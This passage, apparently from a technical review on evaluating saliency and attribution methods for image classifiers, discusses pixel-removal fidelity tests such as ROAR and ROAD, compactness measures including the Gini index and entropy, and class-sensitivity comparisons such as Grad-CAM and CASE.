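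4. For each selected pixel, with probability 0.01, also set a square of pixels to zero, with a random side length from 1 to 10.
5. Train on the damaged images with their usual labels.

The procedure doesn't use any importance map, so one training run is enough to compare all estimators. Brocki and Chung then compute the maps and the removal curves on the new network, again with zeros as the replacement. These are some of the fidelity areas for a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on Food101:

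| Estimator | Ordinary training | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad × input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Input × Gradient, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |

Squared SmoothGrad squares each noisy gradient before averaging, so its scores have no sign. With ordinary training it ranks first of the nine variants tested, and signed Integrated Gradients ranks eighth. With augmentation, Integrated Gradients rises to second and squared SmoothGrad drops to fourth, although squared SmoothGrad's area hardly changes. The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±1.0, so sampling noise can't explain the reversal.

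The score for signed Integrated Gradients also rose from 15.9 to 61.8 on ImageNet and from 14.0 to 59.6 on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. But accuracy fell from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10. The kind of damage also matters. Brocki and Chung trained other networks with random erasing, an older technique that covers one rectangle per picture. These networks kept their accuracy on Food101, but their logits still fell immediately in the LIF order.

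Brocki and Chung's explanation is that artefacts had obscured how useful the signs are. If the holes lower the logit more than removing counter-evidence raises it, both curves fall and the area between them is small.

Another possible reason for the rise is that a network trained on pictures full of holes responds more evenly to single pixels, so gradient-based scores describe it better. Since the maps and the curves both come from the new network, we can't tell from these areas how much of the gain comes from a better test and how much from a model that is easier to explain.

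### Remove and retrain

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) had proposed a more drastic remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR). ROAR deletes a fixed share of the pixels in every training and test picture, choosing those the estimator ranks as most important to the original network. A new network then trains on the altered training pictures, and lower accuracy on the altered test pictures indicates a better estimator. Because the new network trains only on pictures with deleted pixels, the deletions are not unfamiliar input when it is tested.

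ROAR trains new networks for each estimator and each share of removed pixels, and Hooker and colleagues repeat each training run five times. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight estimators at five shares with three repetitions, for a total of 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so it used CIFAR-10.

ROAR can reverse the results of pixel-flipping. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which also used CIFAR-10, reports that when Integrated Gradients chose the pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the image was gone. Grad-CAM was among the best estimators. A likely reason is that a retrained network learns to fill in isolated holes from the pixels around them but cannot fill in a large connected hole. Retraining therefore turns the advantage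 of scattered rankings into a disadvantage.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a further problem: the shape of the holes can give away the class. If an estimator removes the fish exactly, it leaves a hole shaped like a fish, and the new network can learn to recognise that. They describe the effect with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the picture after removal. Then

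I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where the vertical bar means "given". The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels reveal about the class once the mask is known, and this is what the test is supposed to measure.

Suppose the class is whether an object is on the left or the right, each equally often. A perfect map removes the whole object and leaves a black hole. The remaining pixels contain no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The position of the hole determines the class, so the second term is 1 bit. The third term is 0 because the hole is visible in the picture, so knowing the mask adds nothing. The total is 1 bit, which is enough for the retrained network to be right every time, so ROAR would give a perfect map the worst possible result. If the replacement pixels hid the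 hole completely, the third term would be 1 bit, the total would be 0, and accuracy would fall to chance.

The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network classified almost 80% of pictures correctly, compared with about 85% for a network given the full pictures.

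### Filling the holes without retraining

Rong and colleagues therefore disguise the removed pixels. They set each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by their smoothness. Their test, remove and debias (ROAD), fills in pixels this way and uses the original network without retraining it.

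They compared eight estimators on CIFAR-10, ranking them once by the MIF order and once by the LIF order. With a constant colour in the holes, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero, with or without retraining. With the new filling, it was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. The new filling also made the rankings depend much less on retraining. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for the MIF order, and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the LIF order. Evaluating one estimator took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

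These figures are a good argument against spending compute on ROAR. They are weaker evidence about other estimators, because all eight estimators tested were versions of Integrated Gradients or of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method.

The shape of the mask still matters. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) smoothed importance maps without using the model again, so the smoothing could not add information about the model. The smoothed maps nevertheless did better on ROAD in most comparisons. This improvement may be real, since smoothing can cancel noise in a map and so improve its ranking. But the smoothed maps also make more connected holes, and the test can't separate these two effects.

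### One missing patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid the leak by choosing the holes at random, so that a hole can't reveal the class. They divide each picture into 16 patches and fine-tune an existing network for 30 passes through the ImageNet training data, with one random patch set to zero in half of the pictures. For each test picture, they then delete one patch at a time, record how far the target logit falls, and compute the rank correlation between these falls and the summed importance scores in each patch. The average correlation across pictures is the in-domain single deletion score. It is 1 if the importance maps rank the patches correctly in every picture.

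Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours and raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 76.9%. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, rose from 81.4% to 82.7%. Hesse and colleagues also deleted the patch whose removal lowered accuracy most. The ResNet-50 classified 41.9% of these pictures correctly before fine-tuning and 54.0% after, so the unfamiliar hole probably caused a good part of the drop in accuracy.

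Even the best general-purpose estimator, a version of Integrated Gradients, reached only 0.25 on the ResNet-50, while BagNet-33, a network designed to be easy to explain, reached 0.80. Scores were lower on ViT-B/16 than on the ResNet-50, and the same version of Integrated Gradients and a form of relevance propagation scored highest there. Filling the removed parts with a heavy blur instead of zeros, in both fine-tuning and testing, changed the ranking little; it correlated at 0.96 with the original.

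As in Brocki and Chung's experiment, signed scores did better than absolute ones for the stronger estimators. But Hesse and colleagues found that this can happen without any fine-tuning. In an ordinary step-by-step removal test, absolute values did better when the researchers ranked all pixels by the map of the intact picture, but signed scores did better when they computed a new map after every step. A pixel's sign can change once much of the picture is gone, so the original map may give the wrong sign. Outdated signs could partly explain signed Integrated Gradients' low score on the ordinary Food101 network, in addition to any artefacts.

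The two tests give conflicting results on smoothing. The signed SmoothGrad variant had the largest area on Food101 after augmentation, but averaging over noisy copies lowered the in-domain score of every estimator Hesse and colleagues tried it on. Their test also doesn't evaluate combinations of patches, so, like the box test, it has trouble with inputs that can substitute for each other.

### Whether a retrained model is the right one to test

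A developer who wants to understand a network in use may object that retraining produces a different network. Brocki and Chung raise this objection to ROAR, and it seems right, because ROAR tests a map of one network on others. Suppose a classifier recognises a tench only by the fish and ignores the angler's hands. If the fish is removed from every training picture, a new network can learn to use the hands and remain accurate. ROAR would then give a low score to a map that was correct about the original classifier. Brocki and Chung suspect that this is why ROAR ranked the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients below a random ranking, when several other tests put Integrated Gradients above a random one.

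The objection has less force against augmentation and the in-domain score, because both use the same network for the map and the test. Their results are valid for that network, but whether they carry over to the original network depends on how similar the two networks are. Hesse and colleagues found that the probabilities the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50 gave to the target class differed by an average of 0.049, compared with 0.133 between the ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. For Grad-CAM maps, the differences were 0.047 and 0.193.

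So fine-tuning changed the network much less than switching to another architecture would have. That is a lenient comparison, though, and 0.049 is still more than a third of 0.133. Comparing with a second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, would be stricter. Brocki and Chung's augmentation is also heavier, with far more holes per picture, and it lowered accuracy on Food101 by two points. I would not assume that an estimator's rank on their augmented network holds for the ordinary one.

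The objection no longer applies if the developer trains with augmentation from the start and then uses that network. Brocki and Chung argue that this can be worth some loss of accuracy.

### Forty ways of removing pixels

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) kept the network unchanged and tested how much the ranking of estimators depends on the method of removal. They combined five kinds of replacement, four sizes of image region and two ResNet-50 networks into 40 set-ups. The replacements ranged from the average colour to plausible new content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. In each set-up, they ranked six estimators and a random baseline on 100 ImageNet pictures.

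The MIF order produced 17 different rankings and the LIF order 23. For instance, when the replacement came from other training pictures, Integrated Gradients ranked ahead of layer-wise relevance propagation and the plain gradient in the MIF order, but behind both in the LIF order. With the diffusion model, it ranked behind both in the MIF order and ahead of both in the LIF order. Someone could therefore often make a preferred estimator rank first by choosing the set-up.

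The difference between the two curves gave only 7 rankings, and these disagreed only about neighbouring and low-ranked estimators. Blücher and colleagues call this difference the symmetric relevance gain. It is the fidelity area computed with probabilities instead of logits. It is more stable because its maximum does not depend on the replacement. If R is the area under the curve when regions are removed in random order, the gain over random removal is R − MIF for the MIF order and LIF − R for the LIF order. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so these gains can be at most R and 1 − R. If a harsh replacement makes R = 0.2, the MIF order can gain at most 0.2 and the LIF order at most 0.8. A gentle replacement with R = 0.8 reverses these limits. R cancels when the two gains are added, so the maximum of their sum is always 1.

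This requires only a second removal curve, and it works with replacements that take little compute. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, and taking the difference does not remove every artefact. The Food101 results are also differences between LIF and MIF curves, and their ranking still changed completely when the network had trained on damaged pictures. If speckles make the output collapse in both orders, little area remains between the curves, however good the map is. Blücher and colleagues would have seen less of this, because they averaged the scores within each region and removed whole regions, the smallest of which covered about ten pixels.

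### The blur in the 2024 study

Brocki and colleagues did not retrain the transformer. They justify their 14-pixel blur by citing Brocki and Chung (2022), *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*. According to that paper, a weak blur leaves too much information in the picture, while a strong one is more likely to create artefacts. They required accuracy to fall to zero on fully blurred pictures and settled on 14 pixels. This requirement ensures that the blur removes enough information, but it doesn't limit the artefacts.

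They estimated the artefacts separately, by blurring each picture according to the map of a different picture, shifted by a random distance. Such a mask has the usual shape but is unrelated to the picture, so any difference between the MIF and LIF results must come from the shape. From this they calculated an upper limit for the share of the accuracy loss due to artefacts. The limit was low enough that all four estimators they tested still did better than a random ranking.

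These results all come from a ResNet-50, and a replacement that suits one network may not suit another. Blücher and colleagues found a large difference even between their two ResNet-50s. One network's predictions became uncertain when regions were replaced with a flat colour, while the other, whose training had included more varied distortions, still recognised heavily covered pictures. So 14 pixels may not be a good choice for a DINO transformer.

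Transformers may cope better with missing patches. Before any fine-tuning, the ViT-B/16 tested by Hesse and colleagues kept 71% of its accuracy when the most damaging patch was removed, compared with 55% for the ResNet-50. The fidelity areas of the seven estimators in the 2024 study whose maps have patch resolution are therefore probably comparable with one another. This result is less reassuring for Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels. Signed Integrated Gradients improved almost sixfold on Food101 once the network had been trained on images with holes, so its fidelity area on the transformer could be much too low.

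This problem affects the box test less because the test blurs one connected square and leaves the rest of the picture intact. I think CDAM's lead on that test is better evidence than the fidelity areas of its advantage over the pixel-level methods.

Vision transformers, unlike convolutional networks, also allow the tokens of removed patches to be left out. Blücher and colleagues found that this affected a transformer's predictions and internal activations much as filling the holes with a diffusion model did. For the patch-level estimators, leaving out tokens would avoid both choosing a blur and retraining. Newer work still uses simple replacements, however. *Less is More* (2025) proposes an attribution method for CLIP and other image-and-text models with transformer backbones, and scores it by deletion and insertion, replacing the deleted regions with a baseline value.

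## Scoring compactness by counting near-zero scores

Compactness is easier to measure than correctness because most measures need only the finished map. They don't require blurring pixels or running the model again, so artefacts from removing pixels can't affect the result. The harder problems are deciding which scores count as small and how to treat negative ones.

### Why people want short explanations

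Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, argue that an explanation that uses every input may be too hard to understand, even if it is faithful to the model. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, give the example of a model that decides on loans. Customers, data scientists and regulators would all want a simple reason for a decision, which is hard to give if hundreds of inputs have significant scores.

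A compact explanation is useful only if it is correct. A map that gives one random patch out of 784 a nonzero score and the rest zero is almost perfectly compact, but it contains no information about the model. Brocki and colleagues therefore prefer the more compact of two estimators when correctness and class sensitivity are equal.

A more compact map isn't always better, even among correct maps. If a tench fills half the photograph and the model uses the whole fish, a correct map has to mark half the photograph. An estimator that marks only the eye would get a higher compactness score by leaving out parts of the fish that the model uses.

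### The 5% measure and its results

The simplest measure is the number of inputs with a non-zero score. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried it on a news topic classifier in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020). For one news excerpt, the plain gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients each gave a non-zero score to 25 words, so the count could not distinguish them. Gradient methods seldom give an input a score of exactly zero.

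Brocki and colleagues avoid this problem by also counting small scores as zero. For each map, they take 5% of the highest score as the threshold:

compactness = (number of pixels with a score of at most 0.05 × the map's maximum) / (number of pixels)

The threshold is "smaller than 5%" in the text but "lower or equal" in the caption of the results. The difference matters only in rare cases, such as a Grad-CAM map in which every sum was negative and was set to zero. That map scores 0 under the first wording and 1 under the second.

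These are the averages over the two-object set:

| Estimator | Compactness | Can scores be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| CDAM | 0.88 | Yes |
| Integrated CDAM | 0.88 | Yes |
| Input × Gradient | 0.88 | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.84 | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | 0.80 | Depends on the implementation |
| Smooth CDAM | 0.75 | Yes |
| Partial LRP | 0.74 | Depends on the implementation |
| Attention map | 0.56 | No |
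| Grad-CAM | 0.54 | No |
| Relevance propagation | 0.48 | No |

Compactness can't be used alone to judge an estimator. SmoothGrad scored 0.80 for compactness, although its fidelity area was no better than that of a random ranking. Input × Gradient tied with CDAM for first place in compactness, but CDAM did much better on both tests of correctness.

Compactness is more useful for comparing CDAM, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation, whose fidelity areas were within 11 points of one another. If the three are equally correct, CDAM's compactness score of 0.88 is a reason to prefer it. However, CDAM also did better on the box test, so they may not be equally correct.

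Smooth CDAM has the largest fidelity area on this set but is less compact than the other two forms of CDAM. This may be because the noise it adds to the tokens gives some background patches attention they would not otherwise receive. Averaging alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Integrated CDAM also averages over 50 steps and still scores 0.88.

### How much depends on the threshold

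Suppose a map has 100 pixels, of which ten score 1.0 and ninety score 0.04. With a threshold of 0.05, the ninety count as near zero and the compactness is 0.90. If the ninety score 0.06 instead, the compactness is 0, even though the two maps would look almost the same to a reader.

Now suppose one of the ten high pixels rises from 1.0 to 2.0 while the ninety stay at 0.06. The threshold rises to 0.10, so the ninety now count as near zero and the compactness returns to 0.90. This sensitivity to a single pixel matters most for estimators that score each pixel separately, because their maps contain 50,176 different values instead of 784 and so are more likely to include an extreme one. A few isolated extreme scores could account for part of Input × Gradient's 0.88.

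Subtracting a constant from every pixel can also raise the score without making the map more or less correct. Subtracting 0.06 from every pixel of the second map leaves ten pixels at 0.94 and ninety at 0, which gives a compactness of 0.90. The fidelity area and the box test result stay the same. Software that rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 before displaying it performs this kind of subtraction, so the score can depend on whether the researchers counted near-zero pixels before or after rescaling.

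Averaging the result over all thresholds from 0% to 100% of the maximum would remove the sudden jumps. For a map without negative scores, this average equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean score to the maximum. It is 0.86 for the first map and 0.85 for the second, which seems reasonable for two maps that look alike. The third map, with its single pixel at 2.0, gets 0.92, so the average still depends on the maximum.

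### Negative scores

Read literally, the definition counts every negative score as near zero, including strong counter-evidence, because any negative number is below 5% of a positive maximum. This conflicts with Brocki and colleagues' description of the measure as a count of "near-zero importance scores". It also treats the parts of the map that show counter-evidence as empty, although they present CDAM's ability to show counter-evidence as one of its advantages.

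The effect could be large on pictures with two objects. Suppose a tench covers 12% of a photograph, a retriever 32% and the background the remaining 56%. With tench as the target, CDAM gives the tench high positive scores, the retriever strongly negative ones and the background scores near zero. The literal definition gives this map 0.88, and it gives 0.56 to an attention map that highlights both animals. These figures match the published averages for CDAM and the attention map, even though both maps in this example leave only the background blank. With absolute values, both would score 0.56.

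I chose the percentages to produce this match, and the real difference may have another cause. Brocki and colleagues argue that CDAM in effect multiplies each patch's attention by its relevance to the target class. A patch with high attention but little relevance would then score near zero, which would make CDAM more compact than the attention map even without counting negative scores. We can't tell from the published averages how much each cause contributes.

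The sign problem matters less for the comparison with Grad-CAM, because the negative sums that Grad-CAM sets to zero also count as near zero. Setting CDAM's negative scores to zero would leave its literal compactness unchanged, so the literal definition treats the two methods alike. It then measures how concentrated the supporting evidence is, which is reasonable, but not the size of the whole explanation.

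Negative values can raise an estimator's compactness score, as random noise shows. In a 28 × 28 grid of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the largest value is about 3.2 standard deviations on average, so the threshold is about 0.16. About 56% of the values lie below that, most of them because they are negative, so the noise would get a compactness of about 0.56, the same as the attention map. If we take absolute values first, the largest value is about 3.4 and the threshold about 0.17. Only about 13% of the values are that small, so the score falls to about 0.13.

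If a map's positive and negative scores mirror each other, the literal version always counts the negative half as near zero. A literal score of 0.88 then corresponds to 0.76 with absolute values, and 0.80 corresponds to 0.60. If the scores of Input × Gradient are roughly symmetric, its map would still be more compact than the attention map, but by a smaller margin.

Neither the definition nor the discussion of the results mentions absolute values. The README of the published code, *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps (CDAM)*, describes a demonstration notebook and a script for training the classification head, but no compactness evaluation, so it doesn't show whether the researchers took absolute values. The three estimators known to be unsigned have the three lowest scores, which fits the literal reading but doesn't prove it. Reporting compactness with and without absolute values would resolve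 the question without running the model again.

### The Gini index

Chalasani and colleagues measure compactness with the Gini index, which economists use to describe inequality of income. It is 0 if all scores are equal and close to 1 if one input has the entire total. Chalasani and colleagues first take absolute values, so counter-evidence counts as part of the explanation. They then sort the n values from smallest to largest, v₁ to vₙ, and compute

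G = 1 − 2 × Σₖ (vₖ / V) × (n − k + 0.5) / n

where V is the sum of all the values. If a map has only two levels of scores, the index equals the high pixels' share of the total score minus their share of the pixels. In the first example map, the ten high pixels have 10 of the total of 13.6, or 73.5%, and make up 10% of the pixels. The Gini index is therefore 0.635. Raising the other ninety from 0.04 to 0.06 lowers it to 0.549. The index has no threshold, so a small change in the scores produces a small change in the result.

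Chalasani and colleagues used the index to compare explanations of ordinary networks with those of adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered slightly to mislead them. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57%. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, a more common way to encourage sparse weights, raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51%. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) uses the Gini index as a training penalty, which pushes the model to concentrate its attributions on few inputs.

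So compactness depends on the model and the images as well as the estimator. The 2024 scores might differ for a transformer trained another way. Chalasani and colleagues note that most of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is black, so even an ordinary network can have sparse attributions. They therefore report the improvement over an ordinary network instead of the index itself.

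### Entropy

Bhatt and colleagues also take absolute values, and they divide each one by the total to get the input's share pᵢ of the explanation. The complexity of the map is the entropy of these shares:

complexity = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Lower values mean a more compact map. The value is 0 if one input has the entire total and ln n if all n inputs have equal shares. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) still uses this measure for models whose inputs are the columns of a table.

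The first example map has a complexity of 3.46, compared with a maximum of ln 100 = 4.61. Raising e to the power of 3.46 gives about 32, so the map is as complex as one in which about 32 pixels share the total equally. The same calculation gives about 41 pixels for the second map.

Bhatt and colleagues use a two-input example to show that averaging explanations can produce a more complex one. One method gives the inputs scores of −1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Each explanation has a complexity of 0. Their average is −0.5 and 0.5, which has the highest possible complexity for two inputs, ln 2.

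Entropy depends on a map's resolution, even when the map looks the same. Copying each patch's score to the patch's 64 pixels raises the map's complexity by ln 64, or 4.16, but changes neither the Gini index nor the 5% measure. To compare CDAM with Integrated Gradients by entropy, one would first have to bring both maps to the same resolution.

### Effective complexity

The measures so far would all give an excellent score to the map that marks one random patch. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose effective complexity, which also uses the model. It works as follows:

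1. Rank the inputs by the absolute value of their scores.
2. Keep the top k inputs as they are and let the others vary.
3. Measure the expected loss, meaning how far the model's output moves from the original.
4. Find the smallest k for which this loss is below a chosen tolerance.

The result is the number of inputs one needs in order to reproduce the output approximately.

We can't compute the effective complexity of the example maps without a model. Suppose the model's output is the sum of the pixels' contributions, each pixel's contribution equals its score, and every pixel we don't keep is set to zero. Let the loss be the fall in the output, and let the tolerance be 4. In the first map, we need to keep only the ten high pixels, because the other ninety contribute 3.6 in total. In the second map, the ninety contribute 5.4, so we also have to keep 24 of them, which gives an effective complexity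 of 34.

| Map of 100 pixels | 5% measure | Gini index | Entropy | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 1.0, ninety at 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 3.46 | 10 |
| Ten at 1.0, ninety at 0.06 | 0 | 0.55 | 3.72 | 34 |
| One at 2.0, nine at 1.0, ninety at 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 3.64 | 34 |

Higher values mean a more compact map in the 5% and Gini columns, while lower values do in the other two. The first map scores as more compact than the second on all four measures, but the third ties with the first only on the 5% measure. Effective complexity depends heavily on the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance from 4 to 3 raises the first map's effective complexity from 10 to 26.

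On the news excerpt, all three methods had 25 non-zero scores, but effective complexity was 17 for the plain gradient, 13 for Input × Gradient and 6 for Integrated Gradients. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez checked these values by keeping that many of each method's most important words and replacing the rest with random ones. The classifier still gave the original topic in 77%, 75% and 76% of cases, respectively, so six words from Integrated Gradients did about as well as 17 from the plain gradient. This is good evidence that the measure works as intended, but it comes from a single excerpt.

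Effective complexity uses the model, so it also partly measures correctness. The map with one random patch would score badly, because keeping that patch would not preserve the tench logit. For an unsigned map, one could estimate effective complexity from the image's LIF curve by counting the pixels still sharp when the logit has moved by the tolerance. A benchmark that already uses the fidelity area would therefore count some of the same evidence twice, which makes effective complexity less suitable as a separate third score.

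### Where the high scores are

None of these measures depends on where the high pixels lie. Every map measure would give the same result whether the ten high pixels in the example formed one block or ten isolated specks, though a person would probably find the block much easier to describe. Effective complexity would also stay the same, as long as the model responded the same way to the pixels' removal.

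This affects the tie at 0.88 in the 2024 results. In an average Input × Gradient map, about 6,000 pixels are above the threshold. Spread evenly, that would be seven or eight pixels in each of the 784 patches. In a CDAM map, the same share is about 94 whole patches. Counting the connected regions above the threshold would show this difference.

### Whether sparser maps help people

The argument for compactness is that sparse maps are easier for people to use, so the best evidence would come from having people do the same task with maps of different sparsity. Brocki and colleagues did not run such an experiment, but they suggest that future studies examine how people interact with explanation methods. Readers' limited capacity makes a benefit plausible, but we can't infer from it whether a map with 88% near-zero pixels is easier to use than one with 56%.

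It is also unclear which measure best matches what people find simple. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties of explanations, describes entropy as convenient to compute but notes that it may not match how people think of complexity. Nauta and colleagues report Doshi-Velez and Kim's view that proxies such as explanation size are most suitable once user studies have confirmed that people can interpret the kind of model in question.

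Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez suggest using their metrics to choose a few explanations to show participants in a user study, which would make the study cheaper without replacing it. The 5% measure could serve the same purpose, provided researchers report how they treat negative scores and whether the ranking holds at other thresholds.

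## Scoring class sensitivity by comparing the maps of two classes

The simplest test of class sensitivity is to make two maps of one photograph, for instance one for "tench" and one for "golden retriever", and measure how similar they are. The photograph and the network stay the same, so any difference between the maps must come from the change of target class or from random noise that the estimator adds. If the maps are nearly identical, either the estimator ignores the class or the network relies on the same pixels for both classes. Like most measures of compactness, the test doesn't require removing any pixels.

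### Measuring how similar two maps are

Researchers have used several measures of similarity, including the Pearson correlation, which the box test also uses. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation with ranks instead of scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and is 1 for identical maps. The l2 distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the scores, so a larger value means less similar maps. Doubling every score in both maps doubles this distance, although the maps still highlight the same pixels. Another measure is the number of highest-scoring pixels that the two maps share.

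The result also depends on what happens to negative scores. Suppose a photograph has four patches, one showing a fish, one showing a dog and two showing background. The fish patch adds 4 to the tench logit and subtracts 4 from the retriever logit, and the dog patch does the opposite.

| Treatment of the scores | Tench map | Retriever map | Pearson correlation | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
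| Signed | 4, −4, 0, 0 | −4, 4, 0, 0 | −1 | 11.3 |
| Negative scores set to zero | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0, 0 | −0.33 | 5.7 |
| Absolute values | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Taking absolute values turns two opposite maps into identical ones. An estimator can therefore look completely class-insensitive just because someone dropped the signs.

### The highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring class

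In *There and Back Again* (2020), Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and made two maps of each, one for the class that VGG-16 scored highest and one for the class it scored lowest. In one example, these were a Cardigan Welsh corgi and a black widow spider. They expected the second map to be uninformative, since the lowest-scoring class is not in the picture, and the Spearman correlation between the two maps to be close to zero.

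For guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer tested. Excitation backpropagation sends a signal back through positive weights only. Its contrastive version, which subtracts a second map made for "not this class", had the correlation closest to zero. Grad-CAM and two other methods that sum over channels had negative correlations. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute these to the network having learned that evidence for one class is evidence against the other. If so, raising the correlations to zero would lose information about that counter-evidence.

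This matters for the proposed remedy, meta-saliency, which takes one small training step towards the target class before computing the map. It brought the correlation closer to zero for nearly all methods. But in the example pictures, the map for the lowest-scoring class also looked more random, and a random map has a correlation of about zero with any other map. So the shift towards zero isn't clearly an improvement, especially for the methods that started below zero.

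Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, ran the same comparison with the Pearson correlation. They used a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 on two other image collections, COCO and PASCAL VOC. These are the averages over both networks and both collections:

| Estimator | Correlation between the two maps |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52 |
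| Gradient | 0.46 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 |
| Occlusion | −0.10 |
| RISE | −0.24 |

Occlusion covers one square at a time and records the change in the output. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the network's score for the masked picture. Li and colleagues regard a low correlation on this test as necessary but not sufficient for a good estimator.

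Researchers disagree on what the best result is. Rebuffi and colleagues want a correlation near zero, while Li and colleagues consider a negative correlation equally good. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses the absolute value of the Pearson correlation, so −1 is as bad as 1. This would penalize a correct estimator on a task with two classes. The two probabilities add up to one, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and their gradient maps are exact opposites.

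### Other pairs of classes

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, picked two ImageNet classes at random and used a VGG-19 to compare the maps for those same two classes on 1,000 photographs, most of which presumably showed neither. Measured by l2 distance, the maps from guided backpropagation and the older, related Deconvnet hardly changed between the classes. The maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad, a form of LRP and the paper's own method changed much more.

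Deng and colleagues concluded that deep Taylor decomposition, another method that passes relevance backward, was class-insensitive, even though its average distance between maps was larger than that of guided backpropagation. When they looked at the maps, they found that the two were practically the same for some photographs. For others, the map of a class with a negative logit was zero everywhere, so its distance from the other map was large.

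The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) computes the Spearman correlation between the map of the true class and the maps of other classes for seven methods. It concludes that most of the methods, with the exception of Grad-CAM, are not class-sensitive. However, its figure uses a single photograph, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

A variant called Random Logit draws the second class at random for each input. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) applies it to a network that predicts which decade a temperature map comes from. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* also uses Random Logit, but treats it as a check that the explanation is specific to its target, not as a test of faithfulness. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which deals with satellite and aerial images, warns that the measure can mislead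 when a third class in the picture influences both logits, because that class's region can score highly in both maps and make them look alike.

Guided backpropagation did badly on every measure in the larger comparisons, so its insensitivity to class is among the best-supported findings in this field. It is insensitive because its backward rule discards negative signals as it propagates them back through the network. Grad-CAM did well wherever these researchers tested it, but they compared classes that the network was unlikely to confuse.

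### Grad-CAM and the two most probable classes

In *CASE* (2025, revised 2026), Williamson, Ji and Dwyer set a harder task by comparing the maps of the two classes to which the network gave the highest probabilities. They tested Grad-CAM, four methods derived from it and their own method, CASE, on four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-Large). All six methods make a map by taking a weighted sum of a late layer's channels, but they compute the weights differently. The images came from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10.

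For each network and dataset, the test works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 validation images at random and keep those that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make one map for the most probable class and one for the second most probable.
3. Take the 5% of pixels with the highest scores in each map, and compute the share that the two maps have in common.
4. Use a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to decide whether the median overlap is below 50%.

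In a separate check with 500 images per network, about 80% remained after the first step, so the main results probably rest on about 800 images per network. The Wilcoxon test subtracts 50% from each image's overlap and ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. It then adds up the ranks of the negative and positive differences separately. If the negative total is larger than chance would easily produce, the p-value is small, and Williamson and colleagues count the method as class-sensitive on that network.

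These are the p-values on ImageNet. Values below 0.05 are passes.

| Method | ResNet | VGG | ConvNeXt | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, last normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | < 0.0001 | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
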